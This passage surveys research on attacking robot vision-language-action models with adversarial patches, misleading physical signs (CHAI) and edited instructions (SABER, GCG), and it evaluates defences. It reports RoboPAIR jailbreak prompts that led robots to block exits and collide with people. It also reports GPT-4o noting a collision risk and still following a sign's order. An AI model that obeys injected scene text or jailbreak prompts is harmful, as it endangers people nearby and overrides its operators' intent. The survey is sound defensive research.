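The random patch did little harm, so the pattern on the other patches must matter. The benefit of the special objectives is less clear. In the simulator-trained column, the ordinary attack did as well as any, and it beat the wrong-direction objective in both columns. The greatest-distance objective helped in the other column, where it still made every attempt fail. It also moved the arm further off course. For one position dimension, the average error was 21.0% of the largest possible error, compared with 14.1% for the ordinary attack.

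These rates include failures that would have happened anyway. A failure rate of 70.7%, compared with a normal rate of 23.5%, means the patch spoiled about 62% of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded.

A failed task also doesn't prove that the attacker controlled the arm, since an arm that can't move sideways will fail at most tasks. The supplement to *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* gives better evidence of control, because it reports attacks that aimed for particular non-zero movements. The targets ranged from −1 to 1, and the model's output missed them by 0.05 to 0.13 on average, so the attacker can steer a single dimension fairly accurately. Whether this ruins the task depends on the dimension. When the attack blocked rotation around one axis, about a third of attempts still succeeded, because picking up a bowl doesn't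 require the hand to turn that way.

### The same attack on a real arm

Taowen Wang and colleagues also tested a greatest-distance patch on a UR10e, an industrial arm, using an over-the-shoulder webcam. Over 100 trials, the patch made just over 43% of attempts fail, compared with 100% in the simulator. The tasks included putting a small object, such as a carrot or an ear of corn, on a plate and turning a pot upright. According to the supplement, the researchers counted only tasks that the model could do without the patch, so failures unrelated to the patch should not inflate the figure much.

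Part of the gap comes from how the simulator tests worked. Software pasted the patch into the camera image with every pixel intact, always upright, and in a spot chosen to avoid covering the robot or the objects. A printed patch has to work despite changes caused by printing, lighting and the camera's angle, as the stop-sign stickers did, but the random changes used in its design covered only rotation and skew. Lu and colleagues add that footage of real robots has more clutter, noise and motion blur than simulated footage. They did not test these causes separately, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

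The 43% may also overstate the pattern's effect, because the researchers did not report trials with a harmless print in the same place. Some of the failures on the real arm could have come from having an unfamiliar object in view. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Han, Yao and colleagues (2026) put an ordinary, unaltered picture in the simulated scene, and OpenVLA's failure rate rose from 23.5% to 39.5%.

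Several of the patches looked like the joints of a robot arm, which hints at why they work. Taowen Wang and colleagues suggest that a model trained mostly on one robot, filmed from a few positions, learns to rely on that robot's appearance and misidentifies the patch as part of the arm. This is plausible but untested. It would also explain why the patches transfer poorly to other models. On LLaRA, a different robot model, they raised the failure rate by at most 6 to 15 percentage points, depending on task difficulty.

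### Attacking a model the attacker doesn't have

Lu and colleagues tried to build one patch using OpenVLA that would also work on other robot models. Their method, UPA-RFAS (CVPR 2026), attacks the vectors that the vision encoder and projector produce instead of the final movement, because different robot models may represent an image similarly even when they turn it into movement differently.

They checked this by fitting a single linear map from one model's image vectors to another's, and the map explained about 65% of the variation. Write z for the vectors of the attacker's model, g for those of the victim, A for the linear map and ε for the largest change in what the map fails to explain. If the patch changes z by Δz, then it must change g by at least

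‖Δg‖ ≥ σ · ‖Δz‖ − ε

where σ is the smallest factor by which A stretches any vector. A large enough change in the attacker's model therefore guarantees a change in the victim's. The guarantee is only as good as its constants, though. If A flattens some direction completely, σ is zero and the formula promises nothing. With about a third of the variation unexplained, ε may also be large. Nor does a changed description of the image have to cause a wrong movement. The experiments, not the formula, have to show that the patch transfers.

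Several additions strengthen the attack. Before each round of changes to the patch, the method adds a faint perturbation to the image that partly cancels the patch's effect, so it must find changes that work despite the perturbation. Another term draws the model's attention from the relevant parts of the scene to the patch. A third makes the patch resemble words such as "pick up" or "left" in the model's internal representation, and differ from the actual instruction. These last two terms contributed little. In one set of transfer tests, the victim model completed 61.5% of tasks under the full attack and 62.5% or 63.5% when the researchers left one of them out. It completed 85.75% when they removed the terms that shift the image vectors.

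The patch worked very well on unknown models that were close relatives of OpenVLA. One version, trained with a different recipe and tuned on all four groups of tasks, normally succeeded 98.25% of the time. The patch cut that to 5.75%, while the best of the older patches cut it only to 41.25%. A patch built on real footage cut it to 40.25%. The same method barely worked against π0, a model with a different design and different training data. Success fell from 92% to 86%, or to 83.5% with the patch built on real footage.

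On a real arm, the patch made every attempt fail, across three tasks and in different positions. Lu and colleagues present these trials as a qualitative demonstration, and there were too few to give a reliable failure rate.

### Watching only the start of a task

Xiaofei Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, relaxed another assumption of earlier attacks, that the attacker can design the patch from recordings of whole tasks. Their attacker sees only the first few frames, makes a patch and leaves it in the scene for the rest of the task.

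The method places the patch on the small square of the last available frame that the model associates most strongly with the words of the instruction. It then optimises the patch to move the model's attention away from the objects named in the instruction and to bend the hand's path. To bend the path, it tests 100 directions in which the hand could go next, finds the one that would make the path curve most sharply, and pushes the model's output that way. A sharp turn early on is hard to correct later, especially when the patch is still interfering with the model's ability to locate the object.

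Tasks in the simulator could last between 220 and 520 steps. The attack made OpenVLA fail in 58.7% of attempts on average when given 10 frames, and in 81.0% when given 30. Older attacks given 30 frames caused failure in about 59% of attempts. More frames did not always help, since an attacker who watches longer has less of the task left to disrupt. Making a patch took under a minute on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 6 to 13 minutes for an older method that used the whole recording.

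These rates can't be compared directly with those in the 2024 study. One older attack scored only 12% on the long tasks here, but in the tests by Taowen Wang and colleagues, OpenVLA failed 46.3% of those tasks with no patch. The two groups must have set up or counted their runs differently.

The results on a real arm are the strongest so far. The researchers printed an 18 cm square patch, stood it facing an overhead camera and ran OpenVLA 50 times per condition on each of two tasks. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger between bowls fell from 58% to 8%. On both tasks the patch prevented more than four-fifths of the usual successes, about twice the rate on the UR10e. The difference may be because the viewing angle was better or because this method designs each patch for the scene it will attack. Again, the researchers did not compare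 the patch with a harmless print of the same size.

The attacker needs information from inside the model, including its attention maps, and a way to compute which changes make the patch more effective, but doesn't need to know how the task will unfold.

### Ordinary-looking patches and chosen objects

Most of these patches look like coloured static, so people nearby are likely to notice them. Han and colleagues designed DURA to produce patches that look like ordinary pictures. It uses a diffusion model, which generates images by starting with a noisy picture and removing the noise in small steps. DURA adds some noise to a normal picture, then uses the model to remove it. After each step, DURA changes the picture slightly to bring the robot's predicted movement closer to the attacker's target. The model keeps moving the result back towards something that looks natural.

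With access to the robot model, the gradient gives the direction of the nudge. Without it, the attacker can estimate the direction by trial. They create K random variations ε₁, …, ε_K of the current picture, submit each to the robot model and record how far the returned movement is from the target, which gives a loss L_k. The estimate is

g = (c/K) · Σ (L_k − b) · ε_k

where b is a reference level for the loss and c depends on the amount of noise. A variation that did worse than b adds to g, and one that did better subtracts from it. Stepping against g therefore moves the picture towards the variations that worked.

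In the simulator, this black-box version made OpenVLA fail in 86.0% of attempts, or 79.3% with patches made from real footage, compared with 39.5% when the picture was unaltered. It made π0-FAST, a variant of π0 that outputs movements as tokens, fail in 100% of attempts, up from 20.8%. But by default the attack uses 204,800 queries to make one patch (100 rounds of 2,048). An attacker could send that many to a copy of the model or to an online service that accepts images, but could hardly do so by holding up pictures to a robot on a factory floor.

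Han and colleagues tested the printed patch on a real Franka arm whose task was to put a slice of bread into a basket. The arm froze when they put the patch in view, resumed when they took it away, and froze again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the freeze, though it comes from one task, for which they give no success rate.

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents OAPA, an attack meant to let the attacker choose which object the robot will fail to handle. The patch is a 25 cm square that lies on the table under the chosen object, and the attacker can target a different object by moving it. To design the pattern, OAPA calculates how the square would look from both of the robot's cameras and which parts the object would hide. It then searches for a pattern that changes the last internal representation the model computes before outputting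 a movement. Because the attacker doesn't specify a wrong movement, the same patch can work for tasks that need very different movements.

The researchers designed the patch using FastWAM, a model that combines movement with predictions of how the scene will change. In simulation, the patch cut FastWAM's success rate from 95.5% to 32.5%. But a random pattern cut it to 62.25%, so roughly half the damage came from placing any such square under the object. On LaWAM, a model not used in the design, the random pattern reduced success only from 99% to 92.25%, while the optimised one reduced it to about 37%. The LaWAM results are much clearer evidence that the choice of pattern matters, and that the patch's effect transfers to another model.

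Liu and colleagues also report that they could change which object the robot failed to handle by moving the patch. Establishing this requires checking that the robot still handles the other objects normally. As they point out, a low overall success rate isn't enough, because a patch that made the robot fail with every object would also produce one.

### Models that refine a movement in steps

π0 resisted most of the earlier attacks, and its design seemed a possible reason. It doesn't choose bins. It generates a short sequence of movements by starting with random numbers and refining them in ten steps, a process called flow matching:

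Aₖ₊₁ = Aₖ + v(Aₖ, o)/10

Here Aₖ is the draft after k steps, o is the robot's observations and instruction, and v is a network that computes how the draft should change. If one number in the draft starts at −6 mm and the correct movement is 10 mm, v should be 16, and ten steps of 1.6 mm reach the target. An ideal network would also recover from a bad step, because it recalculates the direction from the current draft.

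A benchmark by Guo and colleagues, published in 2026, had found π0 considerably more robust than models that output tokens. Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, argue that this says more about the attacks than about the model. Earlier methods tried to change the final movement or the description of the image, and ignored the ten steps in between. DRIFT instead looks for a patch that changes v as much as possible at the first step:

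maximise ‖v(A₀, o⁺) − v(A₀, o)‖²

where o⁺ is the observation with the patch in it. The patch is a small sticker on the gripper, two or three centimetres wide, where the camera on the robot's wrist always sees it in the same place.

In simulation, DRIFT spoiled 99.8% of the attempts that π0 would otherwise have completed. The greatest-distance attack from 2024, with a patch of the same size, spoiled 13.2%, and a random patch spoiled 3.7%. Against the newer π0.5, DRIFT spoiled 99.3%, but it needed a patch twice as wide. In five recorded runs with π0, the gripper closed after an average of about four control steps instead of 46. The arm then moved around with the gripper shut and never came near the object.

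The patch stays in view during all ten steps, but designing it to target only the first is enough to misdirect the arm. To see what an early error does, Tae and Lee showed the model the patch at a single step and clean images afterwards. The resulting deviation shrank at first, as it would in an ideal network, but then grew about threefold.

Targeting more steps made the attack less effective. Patches designed against the first three steps spoiled 77.5% of attempts, and those designed against the first five spoiled 79.7%. This is because a change to the patch that disturbs one step may reduce the disturbance at another. The gradients for the first and last steps pointed partly in opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, so adding them cancelled some of each. A technique that removes such conflicts raised the success rate of a five-step attack from 77% to 100%. The later steps therefore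 make the patch harder to optimise, but they don't protect the robot.

DRIFT shows that refining a movement in steps doesn't protect a model from an attacker who has its parameters. It doesn't show that just anyone could stop a real π0 robot with a sticker, because all the tests took place in simulation and the patches transferred poorly between models. A patch built on π0 spoiled only 8.9% of π0.5's attempts, and one built on π0.5 spoiled 24.7% of π0's. The poor transfer could be due to the method as much as to the models, since FastWAM also refines its movements from noise and the patch that Liu and colleagues built on it did transfer.

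### Cleaning the picture and retraining the model

The easiest defence is to process each camera image before it reaches the model, to try to destroy the pattern. Taowen Wang and colleagues tried JPEG compression, blurring, added noise and a reduced range of colours, and found that their attack survived most of them. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues got a similar result. The failure rate caused by their attack fell only from 81.0% to 79.2% with JPEG compression and to 80.2% with blurring.

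Compression worked better against DRIFT. Stronger settings reduced DRIFT's success rate to between 0 and 12% on three groups of tasks, and to around 20% on the long ones. Without a patch, the robots succeeded at 71% to 100% of tasks, depending on the setting. However, when Tae and Lee designed a new patch to account for the compression, the attack's success rate at one setting rose from 2% to 28.7%. Compression still helped, since the attack almost always succeeded without it, but the 2% figure only holds against an attacker who doesn't know about the defence.

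In *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Xu, Koh and colleagues proposed retraining part of the model. Their attack, EDPA, disturbs the vectors that the vision encoder produces. Their defence fine-tunes the encoder to produce similar vectors for clean and attacked images. This addresses the weakness more directly than blurring does, but the rest of the model learned to act on the old vectors. If retraining shifts them, the robot may get worse at its tasks even when there is no attack. It is therefore as important to measure the success rate on clean tasks as the success rate under attack.

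The choice of attack matters as much. In Tae and Lee's comparison, EDPA spoiled 25.3% of π0's attempts and 1.5% of π0.5's, even with the larger patch. An encoder that withstands EDPA may still be vulnerable to a patch like DRIFT, which targets a later part of the model.

All these defences assume that the camera accurately records a scene that someone has tampered with. *Phantom Menace*, a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026, examined interference with the sensor itself, such as a laser shone into the lens. Such an attacker can disturb the whole image without placing anything in the scene. The study covered six kinds of attack on cameras and two on microphones, which matter for robots that take spoken instructions. The researchers simulated the physical effects to test many models and tasks, then checked the attacks on real robots. Their defence was adversarial training, in which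 the model is trained on simulated interference paired with the correct movements.

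## Signs and instructions that redirect a robot through its language model

A robot whose software includes a language model can usually read, so an attacker may be able to misdirect it with ordinary words instead of a computed pattern. The attacker can put the words in the camera's view or alter the user's instruction to the robot.

### Why a model may obey a sign

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied how text on signs can redirect embodied AI, meaning robots and vehicles that an AI model controls. Their paper's title, *CHAI*, is short for "command hijacking against embodied AI". UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) describes the work, a collaboration with Johns Hopkins, as the first academic study of prompt injection through a robot's physical surroundings.

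The robots in the study rely on a large vision-language model (LVLM), which takes in images and text and outputs text. The robot's software sends the model a camera image and a fixed prompt, such as a question about which of two roofs is safe to land on. A conventional controller then carries out the answer. Unlike a VLA, which outputs movements, the LVLM outputs a short answer such as "stop" or "left", so changing that one word changes what the vehicle does.

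The model receives the prompt as typed text and the words on a sign as pixels but, as in a VLA, it processes them together. It is trained to follow instructions and to use what it reads in images. Nothing in this design reliably distinguishes the typed prompt, which it should treat as an instruction, from words that are just part of the scene.

The attacker in the study can't touch the robot or its software and doesn't have the model's parameters. They can put up a sign, know the task and the prompt, and can query the same model beforehand. Burbano and colleagues argue that such prompts often appear in product documents, or leak. Knowing which model the robot uses is a bigger assumption. The study tested whether a sign works on new images, but not whether a sign designed for one model works on another.

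### Choosing the words, then their appearance

A sign with an obvious order often fails to redirect a robot. In one driving scene, GPT-4o correctly stopped the car for people on a crossing despite a sign with an order to go ahead. When the researchers slightly changed the sign's colours but kept its wording, the model's command was to proceed.

CHAI therefore searches for a sign that works on as many pictures as possible:

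maximise Σ 1[f(p, g(Iᵢ, π)) = yᵢ*] over π

Here π is the sign's wording and appearance, and g pastes the sign into picture Iᵢ. f is the model's answer to prompt p, and yᵢ* is the answer the attacker wants. Each picture adds 1 if the model's answer matches yᵢ* and 0 if it doesn't. Using many pictures serves the same purpose as expectation over transformation did for stickers.

In the first stage, a second language model, GPT-4, generates candidate phrases for the sign. It receives a description of the task, the robot's prompt, the attacker's aim and a length limit, and suggests a short phrase. Software puts the phrase on a plain, high-contrast sign, pastes the sign into the training pictures and records how often the robot's model gives the answer the attacker wants. The next request to GPT-4 includes these results so that later suggestions can build on phrases that worked. The researchers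 capped the list at ten phrases to reduce the number of queries.

The second stage searches over the phrases and colours together, using the cross-entropy method, which doesn't require a gradient. Suppose it starts by giving each of the ten phrases a 10% chance and draws 100 signs with random phrases and colours. It keeps the 20 that worked on the most pictures. If 12 of those carry the same phrase, the simplest version of the method raises that phrase's chance to 60% before drawing the next 100 signs. The range of colours narrows in the same way.

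When GPT-4o had to choose a landing roof, the full method succeeded in 72.8% of cases, CHAI's phrases on plain signs in 25.5%, and optimised colours with a different phrase in 6.3%. Burbano and colleagues conclude that wording matters more than appearance, but the different phrase came from an older method that had failed to find a good one, so a low score was likely. In the driving test, they instead used a random phrase from CHAI's own list. With optimised colours, it scored 58.3%, close to the 66.2% for plain signs, while the full method scored 84.2%. According to UC Santa Cruz, it is not yet clear why appearance makes such a difference.

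### Roofs, street scenes and police cars

The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 8B, a smaller model with openly available parameters, on three tasks. Both models date from 2024, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

In the landing test, a drone must choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the attacker's sign is on the crowded roof. The driving test uses DriveLM, a system that prompts an LVLM with a series of questions about six camera views before choosing an action. The researchers pasted signs into real street photographs for this test. The third test uses CloudTrack, a drone system in which a detector finds possible targets and an LVLM identifies the one that matches a description. The drone is looking for a Santa Cruz police car, and the attacker has put lettering on a civilian car.

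For comparison, the researchers also ran each test with no sign and with signs from SceneTAP, an older method in which a model picks the words and their position for a single known picture. The last column shows CHAI's success on pictures that were not used to design the sign.

| Test | Model | No sign | SceneTAP | CHAI | CHAI, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landing roof | GPT-4o | 0% | 6.3% | 72.8% | 71.4% |
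| Landing roof | InternVL | 15.5% | 26.5% | 66.4% | 52.2% |
| Driving | GPT-4o | 6.2% | 55.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% |
| Driving | InternVL | 29.4% | 47.7% | 54.7% | 51.3% |
| Finding a target | GPT-4o | 0% | 77.0% | 92.0% | 91.0% |
| Finding a target | InternVL | 14.5% | 42.5% | 92.5% | 66.5% |

Some of these figures differ from those UC Santa Cruz publicised. In the first version of the paper, Burbano and colleagues reported 68.1% for landing and 95.5% for finding a target, both with GPT-4o. The later version still gives 95.5% in its introduction but 92.0% in its results table. SceneTAP's score against InternVL on the target test also fell from 82.5% to 42.5% in the revision, which widened CHAI's lead from ten points to fifty. The driving figure of 81.8% is the same in both versions.

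The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o because it rarely or never gave the attacker's answer when no sign was present. InternVL gave the attacker's driving command 29.4% of the time without a sign, so the sign added only about 25 points. CHAI's lead over SceneTAP in that row is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about 13 points on each figure.

For the driving test, the researchers defined the correct action as the one DriveLM chose most often in eleven runs without a sign. The success rate therefore measures how often the sign changed the system's usual decision, whether or not that decision was good driving. The target test covers only identifying a car in still pictures, not pursuing it.

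An attacker who knows exactly what the camera will see can make a more effective sign, but only for that view. Landing signs designed for a single picture succeeded 84.4% of the time on that picture and 48.4% on new ones. Simulated rain made little difference to the ordinary landing signs, which still worked on GPT-4o in 72.0% of cases.

The landing test also had a closed-loop version, in which the drone flew through a simulated city and its movements changed what its camera saw. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. With a sign saying the debris-strewn roof was safe, it landed there in 92% of runs. This is higher than the rate on still pictures, but the two rates are hard to compare because the flights used only one pair of roofs and the hazard was debris instead of a crowd.

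### The small car in the corridor

The researchers tested printed signs with a small robotic car in a university corridor, where a second car blocked its path. The correct command was to stop, but the attacker wanted the robot to go forward. The researchers fixed the sign either to the second car or to an object at the side, and photographed the scene from the robot's viewpoint under varied lighting and with the obstacle in different positions.

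GPT-4o gave the attacker's command in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with the sign on the other car and 92.5% with the sign at the side. InternVL did so in 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1% of cases, respectively. The attack therefore worked with printed signs and in poor light, at least indoors and at low speed.

For the baseline, the researchers removed the objects that held the signs, and they did not test a sign with harmless words, so some of the change could come from having an additional object in view. That is unlikely to explain most of it, because GPT-4o's written explanation gave the words on the sign as the reason for going forward.

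### Recognising the danger and going ahead

In one DriveLM scene, pedestrians are crossing in front of the car. Without a sign, GPT-4o tells the car to brake and mentions the risk of hitting them. When a sign with an instruction to turn left is added, GPT-4o still identifies the pedestrians, the other vehicles and the traffic signals, but it chooses to turn left.

In the corridor test, GPT-4o described the car in front, read the sign correctly and warned that moving forward could cause a collision. It then took the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

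In the two examples above, the model describes the scene mostly correctly but makes the wrong decision, whereas stickers on a stop sign cause the sign itself to be misperceived. A sharper camera or a more accurate detector wouldn't fix this, and a better ability to read text may even help the attacker. On new pictures, GPT-4o gave the attacker's answer more often than InternVL in all three tests, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to GPT-4o's better text recognition.

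The distinction isn't perfect, though. GPT-4o read the words correctly, but it justified the left turn by saying that it followed the traffic signal, so it seems to have mistaken a stranger's placard for an official sign. A model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, so these explanations are weaker evidence than the change in behaviour when the sign appears.

Some of the signs contain false information rather than instructions. The sign in the flight simulator made a false claim about a roof, and the lettering on the civilian car falsely identified it as a police car. Human drivers also usually believe the word "police" on a car.

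Burbano and colleagues also tried an ordinary adversarial patch on the landing task. Although they had full access to the model, LLaVA-v1.6, a patch covering 5.5% of the picture succeeded only 10% of the time, and one covering 64% succeeded 40% of the time. The comparison is rough because the main tests used two other models, but it suggests that readable words can be much more effective than a pattern of the same size. Bystanders can notice words more easily, but signs in Chinese, in Spanish and in a mixture of Spanish and English also worked in individual driving scenes, which would hide the attack from some of them.

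### Changing the user's instruction

In *Adversarial Attacks on Robotic Vision Language Action Models*, Jones, Robey and colleagues (2025) attacked the models through their text instructions. The attacker adds a string of text to the user's request and optimises that string with greedy coordinate gradient, a white-box method developed for attacks on chatbots. The method uses the model's gradient to shortlist replacements for the tokens in the string, runs the model on many of them and keeps the one that brings the output closest to the target.

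Puthumanaillam, Dongre and colleagues report in *Trajectory-Level Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) that these strings made OpenVLA output movements the attacker chose, and kept doing so over many steps as the camera image changed. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), Jones and colleagues achieved "full reachability" of the action space of commonly used VLAs, meaning that an attacker can find text to produce any movement the robot can make. OpenVLA has 256⁷ possible commands, or about 7 × 10¹⁶, so they can only have tested a sample.

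To make a robot arm do a different job, an attacker has to change more than one movement. Moving a bowl, for example, requires the arm to reach, grip, lift, carry and release. Puthumanaillam and colleagues therefore looked for instructions that change the final result. Their attacker edits the instruction once, before the robot starts. The edited version must stay close to the original, still read as the same request and not mention the attacker's goal. An attempt counts as a success only if the robot achieves that goal and fails at the original task. In their main example, a small misspelling makes the robot put a bowl on a plate instead of on the stove.

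The search uses the robot's own model as a guide. For each camera image, the attacker records the movement A_b that the model outputs for the original instruction, and the movement A_t that it outputs when told the attacker's task openly. A candidate instruction produces some movement A, and its loss is

max(0, d(A, A_t) − d(A, A_b) + μ)

where d is a scaled distance and μ is a margin. The loss is zero once A is closer to the attacker's task than to the original one by at least μ. The attacker then runs the robot with the best candidates, adds the images it encounters to the collection and searches again. This repetition is necessary because a changed instruction takes the arm to positions it would not otherwise have reached, and a candidate that scores well on the old images may fail there.

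Puthumanaillam and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the robot can end up from a path that achieves the attacker's goal. If εₖ is the error in the movement at step k, compared with a controller that follows such a path, the final deviation after K steps is at most

L · Σ αᴷ⁻¹⁻ᵏ · εₖ

where L and α describe how strongly movements and earlier deviations affect what follows. With α = 1.1 and 20 steps, an error at the first step counts about six times as much as the same error at the last. The derivation assumes that small changes in movement have proportionately small effects. That breaks down when the gripper closes, since a millimetre can decide whether it picks up the bowl.

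The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on seven of the nine VLA designs evaluated. It was tested in simulation and on hardware.

Small edits to an instruction matter mainly when a person or a filter checks the text before the robot receives it, because otherwise an attacker who controls the instruction could ask for something else. The attacker also needs a way to alter text between the user and the robot, which is a different kind of access from putting up a sign.

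### Small edits without access to the model

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) automated the search for harmful edits without using the robot model's parameters. They trained a small language model to edit instructions by trial and error. It could change characters, replace words or insert clauses, with at most four tool calls and 200 changed characters per instruction. After each attempt, the robot carried out the edited instruction in the LIBERO simulator, and the researchers rewarded the editing model according to the damage and penalized it for conspicuous changes.

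The researchers trained three editors against π0.5. One was meant to make tasks fail, one to make them take longer, and one to cause more violations of limits on things like collisions and force. The researchers tested the editors on 12 new tasks with six robot models, including π0.5.

The first editor reduced the average success rate from 93.9% to 73.3%, a drop of 20.6 percentage points, which the paper gives as "20.6%". π0's rate fell from 91.7% to 65.0% and π0.5's from 96.7% to 80.0%, so the robots still completed most tasks. The second editor raised the average number of movements by 55%. The third raised violations by 33%, but the simulator counted more than 600 per task even without an attack, so most of them can't have been serious accidents.

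The damage was concentrated in one group of tasks, LIBERO-Goal, where success fell from 100% to 51.1%. In two of the other groups it fell by only 8.9 points. LIBERO-Goal uses the same scene for different tasks, so a model can't tell from the picture what the robot should do. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the planning that LIBERO-Goal tasks require. A simpler explanation is that in the other groups, a model can often guess the task from the scene even when the instruction is damaged.

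The size of the edits depends on the attack's aim. The editor that made tasks fail changed 13 characters on average, about half the length of an instruction like "put the bowl on the plate". The editor that prolonged tasks changed 122, almost five times the length of that instruction.

It is also unclear how many of the failures were mistakes. One of the editor's tools swaps attributes, and others remove or replace words. If an edit changes which bowl the instruction refers to, a robot that picks up the other bowl has followed the instruction, but the study counts this as a failure on the original task. Puthumanaillam and colleagues deal with this problem by requiring that the edited text still read as the original request, but SABER has no equally strict rule. The comparison with GPT-5 mini, an ordinary language model given the same tools, suggests that SABER's training added little damage.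 Against π0.5, GPT-5 mini lowered success by 14.5 points and SABER by 16.7, though SABER made fewer than half as many character changes.

### Images compared with instructions

*VLA-RISK*, a benchmark submitted to ICLR 2026, addresses weaknesses in how VLAs carry out instructions and understand images. Comparing the two fairly requires a common test like this, because results from separate studies can mislead. In simulation, SABER's edits lowered π0's success by 26.7 points, while the DRIFT sticker spoiled nearly every attempt. Because DRIFT's designers used the model's parameters and SABER's editor did not, this difference doesn't establish that the camera is the weaker point. The high success rates of Puthumanaillam and colleagues show that text can do as much damage when the attacker can search more thoroughly.

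In *On Robustness of Vision-Language-Action Model against Multi-Modal Perturbations*, Guo, Wu and colleagues tested VLAs with 17 kinds of disturbance to their actions, instructions, surroundings and observations. Models made robust to visual disturbances were no more robust to the other kinds. Protecting the camera input is therefore unlikely to protect a robot against altered instructions.

An attacker can also use a changed instruction to make the robot do a different job, whereas most of the patches in the previous section made the arm fail. To redirect the arm to another useful job, a patch would have to produce a long series of correct movements. A robot that has learned to put bowls on plates can already make those movements, so a changed instruction only has to trigger them.

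Some attacks combine text and images. *When Alignment Fails* (2025) covers attacks on text, on images and on the match between them. *TRAP* uses a patch against vision-language-action models (VLAs) that write out their reasoning before they move. The patch changes the reasoning while the user's instruction stays the same, so the robot might hand someone a knife instead of an apple. CHAI also combines text and images, by placing words where the robot's camera will see them.

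### Which text has authority

Burbano and colleagues discuss several defences against signs but test none of them. One is authentication, in which the robot accepts commands only from people it can identify. This could work in a home, where a robot needs to obey only members of the household, but it works poorly on a public street or in a disaster zone, where strangers, such as a road worker with a hand-held stop sign, may have good reason to direct a robot.

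Authentication also doesn't help if the authorised user is the attacker. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* describes RoboPAIR, an automated method for writing prompts that get past a robot's safety rules. Its prompts led robots to block emergency exits and deliberately collide with people.

UC Santa Cruz says the group plans to study ways to authenticate the text a robot sees. A road authority could, for instance, add a machine-readable code to its signs. An attacker could photograph and reprint such a code, so it would also have to include the sign's intended location. Temporary signs would need new codes whenever workers moved them, and a car would still need a rule for handling signs without codes.

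A second approach treats text in the scene only as information. The robot's software would record that a board carries certain words, but it would take instructions only from the user's request and the robot's own rules. That should prevent a stranger's placard from sending a car across a busy crossing. It would help much less against the sign on the roof or the lettering on the car, which mislead the robot by giving it false information.

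Another problem with the approach is that a robot must obey some signs. A car needs a rule to obey stop signs, and it must then decide what counts as one. A real stop sign is binding because a road authority put it there, but the camera captures only its shape, wording and position, all of which an attacker can copy. Removing all text from the image avoids this decision, but it also prevents the robot from reading the road worker's sign.

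Burbano and colleagues conclude that a robot has to judge whether an instruction is appropriate to its physical state, its surroundings and its mission. This is a sensible aim, but the judgement may be left to the same model that identified a risk of collision and went ahead anyway. In the corridor, a separate distance sensor that could stop the car would have been more dependable, because the text on a sign doesn't affect its readings. However, a distance sensor would not help a drone identify which car belongs to the police.

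A robot could also let strangers' text make it more cautious but never less. A placard could then stop a car but couldn't send it through a crossing. Anyone with a placard could still delay a delivery robot, and an unnecessary stop on a motorway is dangerous. The rule also doesn't help when every option carries some risk, as when a drone must choose a roof to land on.

The user's instruction does have authority, so the task is to make sure the robot acts on what the user meant. Puthumanaillam and colleagues found that surface clean-up of the text, such as correcting its spelling, was not enough for a robust defence. They recommend normalising the whole command, or converting it to a standard form, before the model receives it. This removes the odd wording that their attack depends on, but it can't catch an edit that turns one ordinary command into another, such as by changing a colour or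 an object, because the edited command is already in standard form.

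## Misspelt and look-alike characters in text for translation

A small misspelling made a robot put a bowl in the wrong place, and misspellings can also cause translation systems to make mistakes. Because typing errors are common, researchers first studied them as noise, meaning errors that nobody chose for their effect.

### Ordinary typing errors

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, tested three systems that translated TED talks into English. The char2char system reads and writes single characters, Nematus splits words into pieces, and charCNN builds a vector for each word from its letters.

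The researchers corrupted the source text in several ways. They swapped two neighbouring letters inside each longer word, hit a neighbouring key once per word, or scrambled all the letters. They also inserted real errors collected from Wikipedia edits and the writing of language learners. The BLEU scores for German show how badly the systems coped:

| System | Clean text | Swapped letters | Neighbouring key | Scrambled letters | Real errors |
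|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 6.4 | 1.0 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 10.7 |

A native German speaker easily translated a scrambled passage that the systems could not. The test was harsh, though, because the artificial errors affected every word long enough to contain them, and the real errors replaced about 40% of the German words, far more than in ordinary writing. But when Belinkov and Bisk varied the share of altered words, even a small share lowered the scores substantially.

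### Edits that an attacker chooses

Ebrahimi, Lowd and Dou (2018), in *On Adversarial Examples for Character-Level Neural Machine Translation*, recount how Facebook's translator turned an Arabic "good morning" into "attack them", which led to a wrongful arrest. The system had mistaken one word for another that differed by one character. The error was accidental, but an attacker could search for a one-character edit that causes a similar mistranslation.

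Ebrahimi and colleagues built a white-box search for edits to a translator that reads characters. The translator stores each letter as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, all zeros except for a single 1. The gradient of the loss L therefore has a value for every letter that could stand in that position. Replacing a with b turns one entry off and another on, so the estimated change in the loss is

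∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

An attacker can rank every possible replacement in the sentence with one gradient calculation. The ranking is rough, with a correlation of 0.61 between the estimated and true changes for whole sentences, but the attacker can use it to choose which edits to try first.

Choosing edits carefully hardly helped when the aim was just to ruin the translation. With one inserted letter per word, translations of French text scored 4.7 BLEU under the white-box attack and 4.9 under random edits. The difference was much larger when the attacker wanted to remove a particular word from the translation. For French, successful white-box attacks changed an average of 1.9 characters, compared with 7.7 for random edits, and needed about a quarter as many queries.

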